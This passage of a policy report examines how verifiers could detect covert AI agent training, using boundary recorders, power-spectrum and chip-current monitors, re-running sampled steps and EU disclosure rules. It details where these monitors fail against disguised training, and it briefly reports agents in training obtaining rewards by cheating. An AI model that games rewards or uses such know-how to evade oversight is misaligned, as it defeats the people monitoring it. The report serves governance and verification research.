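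The recorder is more useful after training. Its purpose is to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, such as a trained agent. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter agent is a file of about 16 gigabytes, which the operator would have to account for if it left the data centre. If the operator ran the agent inside the data centre instead, the agent's calls to customers' software would cross the boundary. The verifier could then establish that an agent was running and ask how the operator had trained it.

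Recorders inside the data centre could capture more. One of the layers that Baker and colleagues propose intercepts the data that chips exchange. Where one group of chips generates the attempts and another trains on them, the trajectories, including the simulated replies, have to travel between the two groups. A tap on that link could in principle copy all of them. This is an inference from how such systems work, and Baker and colleagues list analysing this kind of data as an unsolved problem.

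Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting internal traffic instead of reading it. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links inside the group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text but not the large volumes of weight corrections that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. This could restrict large pre-training runs, but it would do little to restrict agent training like that in the experiments described so far. Simia's agent trained on eight chips and WM-R1's on one, so each would fit inside a single group, and the slow links could carry tool calls and replies, which are mostly text.

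### Reinforcement learning uses power mostly for inference

A power meter can register only the chips' physical activity. Chips generate text during inference, the ordinary use of a model, and during training they also calculate and apply corrections to the model's weights. Reinforcement learning involves both inference and weight corrections, and inference can make up most of the computation.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the energy that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generating attempts took 87 percent of the energy used in its own post-training stages. They describe this step as functionally identical to running a large inference service. The chips that generated attempts drew about 600 watts each. The chips that updated the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts each, because they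 spent about three quarters of the time waiting for attempts to finish.

Inference would probably take up an even larger share of the computing in simulated agent training than it did in Olmo's training, where each attempt answered a single question, because a model also has to write the environment's replies. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) describes how using a language model to score the attempts also adds inference, making scoring a third stage that needs substantial computing power, alongside generation and training. A separate model that simulates the environment adds a fourth stage.

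### Detecting the rhythm of training

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for signs of weight updates in a facility's power draw. In a large training run, many chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, and their power draw falls by about 30 percent during the pause. The cycle repeats roughly once a second, so it produces a peak at one frequency in the facility's power spectrum. The frequency drifts as hardware heats up or slows down, which makes the peak harder to detect.

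To follow it, Kimpson and colleagues use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. They cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and measure the signal at 23 frequencies in each frame. The detector then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

*N* is the number of frames, and *k*ⱼ is the number, from 1 to 23, of the path's frequency in frame *j*. *L* is the logarithm of the signal's strength at that frequency, relative to the median in the same frame. Each step to a neighbouring frequency carries a one-point penalty, so within a frame it raises the score only if the signal there is more than about 2.7 times as strong. A real training rhythm scores high even when its frequency drifts, while the load from inference is too irregular for any path to stay strong. In one example, inference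 scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

The detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings that contained inference instead. A simple meter that takes two readings a second is enough, provided each reading averages over no more than half a second. When simulated operators tried to hide their training runs, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of them within a day. But all the recordings came from a mathematical model of a data centre, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real one.

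Agent training may not produce a steady rhythm. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) measured three ways of organising reinforcement learning. Generation and training can take turns on the same chips, wait for each other on separate chips, or overlap. In the first two, weight updates come in bursts separated by long stretches of generation. GTM's agent, for example, took 105 seconds per training step with simulated search. That is a frequency of about 0.01 hertz, well below the 0.3 to 1.7 hertz range that the detector searches. The detector might still find a faster rhythm within each burst, but the stretches between bursts would lower its score, which is averaged over five minutes.

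Simulation could make such a burst easier to detect. GTM's steps took about six times as long with the real search service as with the simulated one. If the update took the same time in both cases, it took up about six times as large a share of the simulated run. No study has tested this, and Kimpson and colleagues limit their claims to training in which all the chips run in a common rhythm.

The detector also responds to any load with a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues name bulk evaluation, in which a model answers a large batch of questions, as innocent work that might set it off. An alarm would therefore be a reason to look more closely, but it would not show whether training had taken place or what kind it was.

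### How much work a power reading leaves unexplained

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much computation could go unnoticed if a verifier knew only the total energy used. Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden work that the reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in that time. Leaving out a smaller term for cooling and other overheads, the energy limit is:

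β = *h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Each declared operation uses between *r*_low and *r*_high of energy, and *r*_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Suppose the declared work uses half the machine, each of its operations takes between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, and a hidden operation takes at least 0.5. Then β is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5, so hidden work equal to half the machine's capacity could go undetected. Hidden work is also limited by the free time on the chips, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

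The worst case on Nvidia A100 chips was 1.16. The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform some kinds of operations faster than the declared kind. An actual attempt to hide work reached at least 0.41. The figure fell to 0.059 when the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions and the operator accepted further restrictions.

Even a margin of 0.059 is large enough to accommodate agent training on the scale of the published experiments. If the same margin applied to a cluster of 1,000 chips, it would equal 59 chips, about seven times as many as Simia's agent trained on. Baker and colleagues focus on uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly because checks on smaller uses would be more intrusive. The post-training of Olmo's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 97,000 chip-hours, or four days on 1,000 chips. A leading developer's agent training may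 be far larger, but a rule against agents would also have to cover training below these thresholds.

### Measurements at the chip

Sensors closer to the chip can distinguish training from inference more reliably. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload, including an idle chip. A classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Training was identifiable mainly by the weight update, which is limited by memory speed and draws less power than the calculations around it.

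Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. With one reading of each per second, their classifier recognised training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine chip models. Accuracy fell to 43 percent against the hardest method of disguising training when the classifier had not learned from examples of it. The method also depends on accurate readings, so the chips would need protection against operators who falsify the data.

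In a run that trains an agent in a simulated environment, these classifiers would probably label the chips that update the weights as training and those that run the simulator or the judge as inference. Both labels would be correct, but neither would show that the run is training an agent. These studies also don't show how well the methods work on reinforcement learning, because they list only other kinds of training, such as ordinary fine-tuning.

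Adding reinforcement learning to the classifier's training examples would not be enough either, because the classifier would still have to distinguish an agent practising airline bookings from a model practising mathematics, and both alternate between generating text and updating weights. Agents that use real tools have to wait for replies, which might leave a recognisable pause, but the training software can fill it by working on other attempts. An agent in a simulation does not have that pause, because the reply is also generated text. None of the power, current and telemetry studies described here tested whether agent training can be distinguished from other training.

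The power use of ordinary processors might be a better clue. Thousands of sandboxes that compile and test programs would load these processors, and simulation would remove that load. In a desktop test by Rahman and Tajdari, a meter at the wall socket registered processor activity that the AI chip's own readings missed. A verifier could compare the power use of the ordinary processors with that of the AI chips, but low processor activity would fit ordinary chatbot training just as well as simulated agent training.

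### Comparing the current with declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tests a different approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the chip's supply current while the chip does only what the operator has declared, then looks for current that differs from that recording. In this test, the declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling.

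The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training samples, including those from all five kinds of disguised training in the test. It detected all 188 training episodes hidden within workloads declared as inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a single H200 and a model of only 168 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on a large cluster.

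An alarm means that the work was undeclared, but it may not be training. The monitor also responded to scientific-style calculations and to a run that calculated weight updates and discarded them all. It depends on a complete set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the monitor flagged all of that permitted work. Other faults in the reference made the monitor miss training without raising any alarm on declared work, so a verifier would have to test it regularly with known training runs.

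If an operator had declared only inference, this monitor would be a promising way to catch agent training, whether or not the environment was simulated, because the weight updates should set it off. If the operator had declared reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the reference would already contain the same alternation of generation and updates, so agent training might pass as the declared work. Nobody has tested whether the monitor can tell the two apart, which it would need to do to enforce a rule that permits some kinds of training and forbids others.

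### Re-running a sample of the declared work

A verifier needs the data and code to find out what a model was learning. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, as do Baker and colleagues. The operator hands over the code, the data and copies of the model from selected points in the run. The verifier repeats a few parts of the run and checks that the results match. The operator also accounts for all its chip time, to show that too little remains for a forbidden run.

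The sampling formula for network records also applies to re-running training steps. EnvACE's training took 470 steps. If an operator had misreported a tenth of them, re-running 30 steps chosen at random would have about a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one false report, provided that each re-run reliably showed whether the step had been reported correctly.

That condition is hard to meet because a model's output is partly random, so the operator would have to save the random numbers or the full text of every attempt. Small rounding differences between chips can also change a word, and with it the rest of the attempt. Baker and colleagues treat this as a problem that verification has to solve, and Cankaya and colleagues also note that exact replay is difficult.

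Simulated training may be easier to re-run than training on live software, although no source tests this. A live website may have changed by the time the verifier repeats a search or a purchase, and a supplier may have deleted the sandbox. A simulated website exists only as a model and a prompt, so a trusted facility with both could regenerate its replies. Re-running EnvACE would require only the policy, the judge and the text of the tasks. Simia would be harder to repeat because it relies on o4-mini, which OpenAI controls. So although simulated training leaves fewer traces outside the developer's systems, an honest developer could document it more completely than training on live software.

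A successful re-run confirms only that the declaration is true. Deciding whether the declared training was allowed still requires a definition of agent training. A ban on tool calls in the training data would also catch ordinary chatbots that use tools, while a ban on rewards for multi-step tasks would miss imitation of finished examples and next-state training. Baker and colleagues consider rules based on measurable properties of models, data and code, but they regard how to choose properties that serve a policy's purpose as an open problem.

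The verifier could also test how well the finished model carries out long tasks, which avoids having to interpret the training data. If the rule concerned autonomy, such a test would serve its purpose more directly than any description of the training. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage and that tests may miss important properties.

### Who could read the trajectories

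The checks differ in what an inspector could read and what the operator would have to reveal. The entries below are partly inferences, because nobody has used these methods on agent training.

| Check | What an inspector could read | What the operator must provide | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder at the boundary | Text that crossed the boundary, if challenged | Selected traffic | The secure facility, and the absence of other links |
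| Power or current meter | No text | Access to cables | The meter |
| The chip's own readings | No text | Regular readings | The chip's protection against tampering |
| Tap between chips | Possibly whole trajectories | Internal traffic | The tap and the secure facility |
| Re-running | Prompts, trajectories, scores and code | Everything the sampled steps used | The secure facility |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know or can show | Access to staff | The witnesses |

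The methods that reveal the most text also expose the most valuable secrets, such as model weights and simulator prompts that describe a customer's private system. Scher and Thiergart discuss protected areas on chips that run only code both sides have approved and keep the data hidden from both. They expect basic versions to be available soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government.

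A language model could do the reading instead of a foreign inspector. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion. Developers already do something similar internally. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes training software that records agents' attempts and container logs, then has AI agents search them for problems. These AI agents found several cases in which the agent being trained had obtained a reward by cheating. Training in simulated environments would produce fewer container logs, but there would be just as many recorded attempts to examine.

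A verifier could use a reviewing model in a trusted facility to estimate, for example, how much of the reward came from tasks with more than five tool calls. This combines two existing ideas, and no study reports how accurate such a review would be. The review would work only if the records were complete, so the verifier would still need power meters or chip accounting to check that the operator hadn't left out any runs.

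### Staff, documents and disclosure rules

People who work on a training run usually know what it is for. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they would work as well for simulated environments as for real ones, because even in a simulated environment someone has to choose the tasks, write the simulator's prompts and define success. However, Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods are reliable for small projects. A secret is hard to keep when thousands of employees share it, but a few people can train a small agent in simulation.

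Internal documents could provide similar evidence while relying less on people's memory. A plan to raise a model's score on *τ²-Bench* or OfficeBench, or a budget that set aside chips for a simulator, would reveal more about the purpose of a run than any measurement of electrical current.

Public disclosure rules only partly cover this material. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary has an item on synthetic data, where providers state whether AI models generated data for the training and which ones. A simulator's replies would seem to fall under this item, since a model writes them and the agent learns from them. But so would sample conversations generated to train an ordinary chatbot, so a provider's answer would not show that it had trained an agent. A provider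 using EnvACE would name the model being trained, since that model also generates the environment's replies.

The Act's documentation requirements are more relevant, because providers have to describe their training methods and what they designed the model to optimise. The EU's AI Office can request this information. An honest description of EnvACE would have to mention rewards for completing tasks with tools, whether or not any tools had run. But the provider writes the description, so the AI Office would need the training records, or a re-run of part of the training, to confirm it.
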